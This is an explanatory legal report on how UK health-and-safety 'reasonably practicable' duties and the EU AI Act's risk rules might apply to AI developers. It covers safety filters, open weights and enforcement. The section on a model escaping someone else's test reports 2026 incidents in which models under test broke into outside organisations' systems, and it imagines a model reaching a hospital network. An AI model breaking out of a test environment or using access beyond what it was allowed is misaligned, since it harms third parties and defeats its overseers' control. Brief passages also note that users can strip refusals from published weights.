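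A customer can take over part of the duty by giving a written undertaking. Suppose a developer sells a vaccine company a version of its model without the virus filter, and the company promises in writing to keep it on a closed network and admit only vetted scientists. If those steps are enough to make the model safe, the undertaking relieves the developer of the duty to design it safely, as far as is reasonable given the terms. The developer must still test the model and pass on what it knows.

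Giving customers a warning has a weaker effect. As enacted in 1974, section 6 required an article to be safe "when properly used", and a person who disregarded the supplier's advice was not using it properly. The *Consumer Protection Act 1987* replaced that wording. A court now considers the supplier's information when deciding whether the supplier did enough, but a customer's failure to read it does not automatically clear the supplier. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not rely on a warning that it knew customers ignored.

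Under the section, a company that imports an article also cannot escape liability by blaming a foreign designer for the dangerous choice. If an AI bill had the same rule, a British firm that imported an American or Chinese model would be responsible for the model's design and so would have a strong reason to demand the developer's test results. The bill would need its own definition of importing, since customers reach most models over the internet.

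### Deliberate attacks by strangers

Nobody in these cases meant to hurt anyone. The closest British precedent for a duty to guard against deliberate misuse is the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, often called Martyn's Law after a victim of the 2017 Manchester Arena attack. It requires those responsible for venues to prepare for attacks by strangers "so far as is reasonably practicable".

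| | Standard tier | Enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|
| People expected at one time | 200 to 799 | 800 or more |
| What the venue needs | Procedures for evacuating people, moving them to safety, locking the doors and telling them what is happening | The same procedures, and measures that make an attack harder or less deadly, such as monitoring, searches and barriers |
| Maximum penalty | £10,000 | £18 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

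The Act became law in April 2025, and the government promised venues at least two years to prepare, so the duties will not apply before April 2027. The Security Industry Authority, which licenses security guards, will enforce them.

The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 shows that Parliament is willing to make people guard against a stranger's crime. A concert hall can search bags and keep its exits clear, even though it cannot stop someone from building a bomb. Home Office factsheets tell venues to consider what is within their control and what resources they have. Considering resources makes the test more lenient than the one in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, under which a duty-holder's wealth does not count.

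A duty on AI developers could copy the tiers, with the strictest requirements for the most capable models instead of the largest venues. The law should arguably ask more of a developer than of a concert hall, because a model might give an attacker knowledge they could not otherwise get, while a hall is only a target.

In 2026 Parliament considered and rejected a direct duty on chatbot suppliers. The House of Lords had voted in March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain content. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), this covered the promotion of terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety, with a longer list for users under 18 that included instructions for suicide. Suppliers would have had to assess and address the risks before release, and offenders could have faced up to five years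 in prison.

The Commons rejected the proposal on 14 April (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). Two days later the Lords decided by 121 votes to 115 not to insist on it (UK Parliament, 2026, *Crime and Policing Bill*). *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, lists a chatbot offence in the final Act, but this is hard to reconcile with the votes.

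The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, instead gives ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act 2023 to "AI services". Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) explains that a chatbot now falls outside the 2023 Act if it talks only to its own user, does not search several websites or databases, and does not produce pornography. Ministers could use the new power to reduce the risk that people use AI services to commit the serious crimes listed in the 2023 Act. Baroness Kidron, who proposed the offences, complained in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) that the power was "not matched by substance".

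The power does not set how much a developer must spend. The 2023 Act mostly requires online services to take "proportionate" measures, so if ministers extended its wording to chatbots, developers would face a test closer to Fingleton's than to gross disproportion.

The 2026 Act creates offences for tools that produce sexual images of children or fake intimate images of adults. The first offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies something "made or adapted" for creating images of child abuse. It is aimed at people who retrain a general-purpose model for that purpose, not at the developer of the original model.

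### Three ways of supplying a model

How much a developer can do about misuse depends on how it supplies the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, so anyone can run a copy. A deployer may build a product on either kind.

| Case | Measures in the developer's hands | When they end |
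|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with monitoring | Choosing training data, testing, filtering requests, checking identities, watching for suspicious use, closing accounts, withdrawing the model | When the developer stops running the model |
| Published weights | Choosing training data, testing how easily users can undo the safeguards, releasing a hosted version first, deciding whether to publish | At publication, except for warnings and safer new versions |
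| Deployer that removes safeguards | Vetting the deployer, contract terms, safeguards the deployer cannot switch off, monitoring, suspending access | When access ends, or on delivery if the deployer has its own copy |

The developer of a hosted model can act on what it learns after release. For example, if it sees that users have found a way around a filter, it can change the filter the same day. Its duty therefore continues after the decision to release the model.

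A developer that publishes a model's weights has to take nearly all its precautions before release. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people, which is again £2 trillion of harm. If the developer hosts the model, notices the danger after three months and withdraws it, the expected harm is £500 million. If it publishes the weights and people use them for ten years, the expected harm is about £20 billion.

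Removing dangerous information from the training data might halve the risk. That would be worth £250 million for the hosted model and £10 billion for the published one. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £2.5 billion for the hosted model or £100 billion for the published one. The difference would shrink if better vaccines or newer models made the old model less important, but the developer can't count on that when it publishes.

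Many safeguards also reduce risk much less once the weights are public. A user who runs a copy can leave out the developer's filter, and with a little further training can often stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. If a competent attacker can remove the refusals in a day, they prevent hardly any harm from that attacker, so the test would not require the developer to spend much on them. If no other safeguard works either, the only way left to reduce the risk is not to publish the weights.

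The sacrifice is then whatever the developer loses by keeping the weights private. A company that would have given its model away may lose little income, and could still sell a hosted version. Researchers and small firms would lose the ability to study and adapt the model, but under HSE's narrow reading their losses do not count. That reading could therefore forbid publication even when the public would gain a great deal from it. Ministers could avoid this by setting a separate tolerability limit for published models.

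Suppose a deployer sells a chemistry tutor based on a hosted model and switches off the developer's filter because it keeps refusing harmless homework questions. The deployer is running its own business and owes its own duty for the risk. But the developer made the filter optional. It could have let only vetted customers switch it off, or supplied a narrower filter that refused fewer homework questions.

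The developer does not have to inspect every deployer. Inspecting 10,000 deployers at £5,000 each would cost £50 million, but if only 200 had turned the filter off, inspecting those would cost £1 million. On HSE's method, the developer would at least have to consider the cheaper programme.

If the deployer has downloaded the weights and removed a safeguard, the developer may not know and may be unable to restore it. The deployer is then much better placed to act, because it can run its own filter. Since it chose to remove the original safeguard, it would also struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

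### When a model escapes from somebody else's test

Responsibility can also be divided before a model goes on sale. The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several incidents in 2026 in which models under test broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In some of these incidents, an outside firm that ran the test with the developer made the mistake.

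Section 3 would apply only if such a break-in endangered people. Suppose an evaluation partner promises to test a model on a sealed network but leaves an internet connection open. The model gets into a hospital's computers and shuts them down, and ambulances have to go elsewhere.

*Octel* is a good answer to a developer who says that the network was the partner's job, because testing a model is as much a part of developing it as repairing tanks is of running a chemical plant. Veal describes the duties in sections 2 and 3 as ones that an employer cannot delegate and that can apply to several parties at once.

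- The developer could have asked for proof that the network was sealed, made its own check before handing over the model, and kept the means to stop the test.
- The partner could have configured the network properly and watched what left it.
- The hospital could have repaired known weaknesses in its systems and kept a way of working without them, to protect its patients.

A failure by one of them does not excuse the others, because each would be judged on what it could reasonably have done. A court could convict both the developer and the partner for the same incident, just as Westleyshire's conviction did not in itself prevent a prosecution of Austin Rover. A contract could decide which company pays the hospital's bill but could not transfer the criminal duty. The written undertaking in section 6 would not help the developer either, because it gives relief only from a duty under that section.

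The developer would still have a defence if its engineers had checked the network that morning and the partner had secretly reconnected it at noon, because the case would then resemble Lord Jauncey's overloaded warehouse. Merely collecting a signed form, as Octel's engineers did, would not be enough for that defence.

### Whether developers would become insurers of all misuse

Developers object that a duty of this kind would make them answer for every crime committed with a general-purpose tool. A model with hundreds of millions of users will have some users who are murderers and many who are fraudsters. RPC reports that Florida prosecutors have sent OpenAI criminal subpoenas after a mass shooting at a university, and are investigating whether the company could be criminally liable for information the gunman got from its chatbot. If every such crime led to a prosecution, developers might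 cripple their models or leave the country.

Liability under the reasonably practicable test depends on the precautions taken, unlike an insurer's duty to pay. In *R v Nelson Group Services (Maintenance) Ltd* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a gas fitter's negligence did not by itself stop his employer from proving that it had done everything reasonably practicable. A developer could likewise show that it had taken every reasonably practicable precaution and that a user had got round them. The developer would have to prove this itself, which is a real burden, but it would not have to prevent every crime committed with its system.

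The usual reply to the objection is that the law covers only risks a company can foresee and control. Foreseeability will protect AI developers less than it protected Austin Rover. Developers publish lists of ways people might misuse their models, and test for them, so they can hardly call those kinds of misuse unforeseeable. Testing less in order to know less would not be a safe defence, because section 3 requires employers to think about dangers that are not obvious, and a court would ask what a competent developer would have found.

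Most of the protection therefore has to come from control and cost. Suppose fraudsters use a model to write convincing emails that cost their victims £40 million a year. A filter might prevent only £4 million of that, because most of the fraudsters would write the emails some other way. If the filter also blocked so many ordinary business letters that the developer lost £100 million in sales, the cost would be 25 times the benefit, and the developer could refuse it even under a disproportion factor of 10. A filter for questions about growing dangerous viruses would annoy far fewer customers and might avert far more harm.

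One weakness of the argument from control is that developers choose how much control to keep. A company that publishes its weights, or lets any deployer switch off the filter, has chosen to give up its ability to intervene later. If the legal duty covered only what the developer could do on the day of the attack, developers would benefit from giving up control, much as a factory would have benefited under *Jester* from not supervising its contractors. A court or regulator should also consider what the developer could have done at release, when it still had the choice.

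## Reasonable practicability and the state of the art in EU law

The British test has survived one challenge in a European court. In 2005 the European Commission sued the United Kingdom over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", which it thought gave workers less protection than EU law required. The case is relevant again because the companies that a British AI bill would cover already have duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties rely partly on a different standard, the "state of the art".

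### Commission v United Kingdom

The dispute concerned a 1989 directive on safety at work. (A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws.) Article 5(1) requires employers "to ensure the safety and health of workers" in every aspect of their work, with no mention of what is practicable. Article 5(4) lets a state excuse employers in unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, or after exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided even with all due care.

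Suppose a press crushes a worker's hand, and the only guard that would have prevented the injury costs fifty times its safety benefit. A British court would probably acquit the employer. The Commission thought the employer should be responsible, because the high price of a guard is neither unforeseeable nor exceptional. It did not claim that workplaces had to be free of risk, and it accepted that an employer might judge a risk too small to need any precaution, but the employer would still be responsible if an accident then happened.

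The Commission had some good evidence. According to the directive's preamble, workers' safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations", and under the British test, cost counts. Some earlier directives had included the words "reasonably practicable", but when Britain and Ireland asked to include them in this one, the other governments refused. ETUI-REHS reports that the Belgian delegation found a cost-benefit criterion unacceptable.

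The British government replied that the directive imposed a general duty to provide a safe workplace and left each state to decide when an employer was liable. It also stressed that the defence was narrow, because an employer had to prove a gross disproportion between the sacrifice and the risk, and the courts ignored the employer's finances. If Britain now drops the word "gross", it will abandon part of the argument it made in this case.

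In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's claim. It held that Article 5(1) does not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the refusal to include the words "reasonably practicable" did not prove otherwise. Britain and Ireland had wanted those words because their courts read statutes literally and might have treated an unqualified duty as absolute.

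The Court then considered whether the British words weakened the duty itself, separately from who was liable after an accident, but did not really answer the question. The Commission had the burden of proof and lost because it had not explained clearly what the duty required. It had called the duty absolute while conceding that it did not require zero risk.

The Court held only that the Commission had not proved a breach, so the ruling does not establish that EU law lets employers weigh cost against safety. ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers’ health and safety* (2007), however, treats the ruling as accepting that financial considerations can limit the duty. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, calls the judgment "more than usually Delphic". He thinks it settled the debate about the 1974 Act for the time being, but left open what "reasonably practicable" meant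 in British regulations that implemented EU directives.

Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi had recommended that the Court dismiss the case as the Commission had argued it, but he also thought that employers should do whatever is technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk. *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) quotes his view that a cost-benefit analysis "does not seem to me to be permissible" under the directive. The opinion was not binding, but McDonald expected the Court to accept the argument if the Commission made it in a later case. Before the judgment, the law firm CMS had warned in *Health & Safety* that a British defeat could end the gross disproportion defence and affect the use of ALARP in safety cases.

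Ireland kept the phrase but avoided the problem by redefining it in a 2005 Act. An Irish employer must exercise all due care, and can refuse a further measure only if it is grossly disproportionate given how unusual, unforeseeable and exceptional the danger is. According to Stewart, this apparently satisfied the Commission. A British AI bill could likewise keep the phrase but make the cost defence harder to use.

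### What Article 55 requires

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, and a British or American developer that puts a model on the EU market must comply with it. The Act's strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. Article 55 requires the provider, the company that puts such a model on the market, to:

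- test it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- maintain "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

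In Article 55, the phrase "state of the art" appears only in the duty to test. The duty to mitigate risk does not specify how far the provider must go or whether cost is an excuse. EU data protection law, by contrast, requires companies to consider both the state of the art and the cost of implementation when they decide how to secure personal data. The Commission could argue that the legislators would have mentioned cost in Article 55 if they had wanted it to count. A developer could reply that Article 56 requires the measures in the EU's code of practice to be proportionate to the risks.

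The code fills in much of what Article 55 leaves out. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the Act. A company that does not sign has to show that it complies in some other adequate way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety and security part may indicate the minimum that governments elsewhere will come to expect of developers.

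### The code of practice

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits its signatories to a state-of-the-art framework for managing systemic risk. Its opening principles add that taking appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", except where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, if a model has never learned any biology, its developer could perhaps use a simple test to rule out help with viruses. The exception does not mention cases where the developer finds the better method too expensive.

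The chapter's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. This standard is demanding, since British nuclear inspectors do not normally ask even for best practice.

A developer must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept. For each systemic risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and explains why its way of using them keeps the risk acceptable. When it compares the model with those tiers, it must leave a safety margin to allow for the model improving after testing, tests missing some of its abilities, and users getting around safeguards.

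Suppose a developer decides that it needs stronger safeguards once its model can guide a novice through half the steps in growing a dangerous virus. Earlier tests of this kind have underestimated models by up to 15 percentage points, so the developer sets a 15-point margin and acts at 35 per cent. If the model manages 40 per cent in tests, the developer has to add the safeguards.

A disproportion factor protects the public from mistaken estimates by raising the amount a developer must spend on a safeguard. A safety margin does so by making the developer treat the model as more dangerous than it appeared in tests. Under the code, the developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, so a margin can stop a release even when every remaining safeguard costs a thousand times its benefit. ALARP alone can do this only if withholding the model counts as a safeguard.

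But the developer chooses both the tiers and the margin. If it sets the tier at 90 per cent of the steps instead of 50, a margin of 15 points hardly matters. The code requires the developer to justify those choices, so the public's protection depends on whether the AI Office is willing and able to reject poor justifications.

### The separate rule for high-risk systems

Article 9 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as software that ranks job applicants, instead requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The provider must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate and give the system's users the information they need. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable".

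The code's safety chapter applies only to the models inside AI systems, not to the systems themselves. If a recruitment firm builds its software on a frontier model, the model's developer has to address the risk that the model will help someone make a weapon, while the firm has to address the risk that its software will reject women unfairly. A company that makes both the model and the product has to comply with both articles.

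Mengozzi's criterion was also technical feasibility, which he read as leaving no room for cost. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A provider could argue that a risk is outside the article if removing it would be absurdly expensive. A regulator could answer that "reasonably" limits which risks the provider must consider, and that once a risk is included, the provider must reduce it as far as technically feasible.

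In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that reasonableness should decide how much risk management is enough. The draft Act they examined required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" with regard to the state of the art. The paper calls that criterion unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. For example, a recruitment firm could nearly always collect more data or run another test for bias, so it would never know when it had done everything possible.

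They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have required a reasonable judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable. Their idea of reasonableness comes from negligence law and from European rules on medical devices. The device rules require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. For example, a manufacturer does not have to make a surgical laser too weak to burn anyone, because it would then be too weak to operate with.

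Fraser and Bello y Villarino also want regulators and the people affected to help decide what is acceptable. This partly answers the objection that "reasonable" means whatever the company thinks is reasonable. But negligence law has no multiplier in favour of safety, so a provider would probably have to do less under their standard than under *Edwards*.

The legislators only partly followed their advice in the final Act. They replaced "as far as possible" with "technically feasible", which is clearer but not obviously more lenient, and did not require the judgement about the remaining risk to be reasonable. Their argument is still useful for interpreting the words "judged to be acceptable", since someone has to make that judgement. StandICT.eu, a technical standards project, describes a European standard on AI risk management that treats defining the acceptable remaining risk as a key task.

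In *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2025) proposes interpreting "state-of-the-art" and "acceptable residual risk" through precaution, proportionality and ALARP, so that a provider does more when a risk is more severe or uncertain. The Act itself does not adopt the British test.

### Three grades of technical standard

The phrase "state of the art" has a longer history in German law, where it is one of three grades of technical standard. The Federal Constitutional Court explained the grades in 1978, in a case where a farm owner challenged the 1972 licence for a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The reactor was a fast breeder, then a new type, which can produce more nuclear fuel than it uses.

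According to Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I*, the Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution that current science and technology showed to be needed. In a farm owner's case, the court had to decide whether this general requirement was precise enough for such a dangerous technology. It upheld the statute because a general requirement would keep up with new knowledge, while fixed technical rules would soon have gone out of date.

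| Grade | What the company must match | For a filter on dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners accept and use | The filter that most developers already run |
| State of the art | The most advanced technique with good evidence behind it, even if few people use it | A better filter that one developer or research group has tested |
| State of science and technology | Whatever precaution the latest science shows to be necessary | A filter that prevents the harm. If nobody can build one, the developer gets no licence |

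The higher grades protect the public better but are harder to apply. Under the lowest grade, a judge can ask what most engineers do. Under the middle one, the judge must decide which engineers are right when they disagree about a new technique. Under the highest, the judge must also take a view on unsettled science.

Even the highest grade did not require certainty. The court accepted that people must live with the small risk that remains once precautions based on the latest science and technology have ruled out harm for all practical purposes. But the legislature may have to reconsider its decision if circumstances change, according to a translation from the University of Texas School of Law. The court also noted that the Kalkar reactor was a prototype, and that building it did not commit Germany to using the technology on a large scale.

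ALARP has no fixed place among these grades, which specify how advanced a precaution must be, because it depends on whether the precaution is worth its cost. It usually requires the lowest grade, since relevant good practice is roughly what competent companies in an industry already do. It rises to the middle grade when a more advanced measure is worth its cost given the risk. It never reaches the highest grade on its own, because a developer that has taken every reasonably practicable measure may proceed even if science shows those measures are not enough.

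The older British duty to do what is "practicable", whatever the expense, looks more like the middle grade. The match is inexact because, under German pollution law, the state of the art depends partly on whether the effort is proportionate to the benefit. The German grades also do not bind anyone who interprets the AI Act. The code's definition sets a standard at least as high as the middle grade, and its rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk has an effect similar to that of the highest grade.

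### One filter in three situations

Suppose a model has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. At £2 million a life, the expected harm is £40 million a year. The developer is considering a new filter, and the law applies a disproportion factor of 10.

In the first situation, the filter halves the risk and costs £200,000 a year, but no company uses it yet. Its benefit is £20 million, a hundred times its cost, so ALARP requires the developer to install it even though its competitors have not. If a university has published convincing tests of the filter, it is probably part of the state of the art too. But if the only evidence is an experiment by the developer's own engineers that nobody else has seen, the developer could argue that the filter is not yet part of the state of the art, whereas ALARP would still require it.

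In the second situation, the filter again halves the risk and the leading developer uses it, but it costs £600 million a year. That is 30 times the benefit, so the developer can refuse it under ALARP. The EU standard is stricter here, because the developer would have trouble refusing the filter under the code. The leader's filter is the state of the art, and a cheaper one that leaves a real chance of a pandemic does not conclusively rule out the risk.

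In the third situation, the filter is the best in the world but removes only 5 per cent of the risk. It costs £4 million a year and averts £2 million of harm. Both standards require it, although the British one would not if it simply balanced costs against benefits. With the filter in place, the expected harm is still £38 million a year. Neither ALARP nor the state of the art would stop the release by itself, because nobody has anything better. The code would stop it if the risk exceeded the developer's acceptance criteria. In Britain, only a tolerability limit would do the same.

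The principles in the code's safety chapter require the assessment and mitigation of a risk to be proportionate to it, which brings the two standards closer together, mostly in the second situation. If the chance of the pandemic were 1 in 5 billion, the expected harm would be £400 a year, and a developer could fairly call a £600 million filter disproportionate under either system. At 1 in 50,000, that argument is much weaker under the code, because the effort must match the whole risk. The British test applies only to the one measure, so a developer can pass it even when the whole risk is large.

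The chapter also allows cheaper methods that are at least as safe. A developer that found a £5 million filter as good as the leader's could satisfy both standards by using it. This gives developers a reason to research cheaper safeguards. Without this option, once one company adopted an expensive filter, every other company could have to spend as much to comply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

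The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a provider and test a model itself if the response is insufficient. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt more than a fine.

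The AI Office also set up ways for people outside it to supply evidence. Employees and contractors can report a provider anonymously. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if it suspects the model's provider has broken the rules. Such a company might well notice an ineffective safeguard before the AI Office does.

The first formal requests for information went out that same month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler,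 whose firm represents providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations. The two companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

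Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, probably because it exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market, while Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from development. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If she is wrong, the AI Act does not cover the stage when these models did their damage. The 1974 Act has no such exemption, although it covers only health and safety.

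Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, and notes that a request does not imply that a company has broken the law. In December Mätzler was still inferring the AI Office's expectations from the requests themselves. Developers therefore know some of the questions the regulator will ask, but apparently have no decision on how good a safeguard must be.

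### Records that would satisfy both

If Parliament put a "reasonably practicable" duty on developers, those that also sold models in the EU would need evidence for two regulators, though most of the records would help with both.

| Record | Use under the AI Act and the code | Use under a British duty |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods, results and known weaknesses | Shows that the testing reflects the state of the art | Supports the estimate of the risk |
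| Risk tiers and safety margins | Shows why the developer judged the risk acceptable | Helps to show that the risk is within any tolerability limit |
| Safeguards adopted, with evidence that they work | Shows how the developer mitigated the risk | Shows that it followed good practice |
| Safeguards rejected, with their cost and the risk each would have removed | Useful if a less advanced measure is enough | Needed to prove gross disproportion |
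| Serious incidents and the response to them | The developer must report these | Shows what the developer could foresee afterwards |

The record of rejected safeguards needs the most care. In the second situation above, a developer might write that it refused the leader's filter because the cost was 30 times the benefit. This would be a good defence in a British court, but the AI Office could demand the same document and use it to show that the developer knew of a more advanced safeguard and chose not to adopt it. The developer would also have to explain, on grounds other than price, why the risk was acceptable without the filter. If it could not, it would have to buy the filter for the EU or keep the model off the market there. Once it had the filter for European customers, using it in Britain as well might cost so little that the developer could no longer rely on its British defence.

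A developer also has to supply the tests, costs and reasons for its own model, and cannot rely on filling in a standard form. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) follows the code's structure, with headings for risk analysis, the decision to accept a risk, and how well the safeguards work, but METR warns that it does not believe the example is state-of-the-art.

Both systems require the reasoning to be done before anything goes wrong. Under *Edwards*, the duty-holder has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice before the accident. Under the code, the developer gives the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, including the conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. The developer must also keep detailed records for at least ten years afterwards, during which the state of the art will change many times. To show what it could reasonably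 have known at the time, the developer should date each entry and keep the research it relied on.
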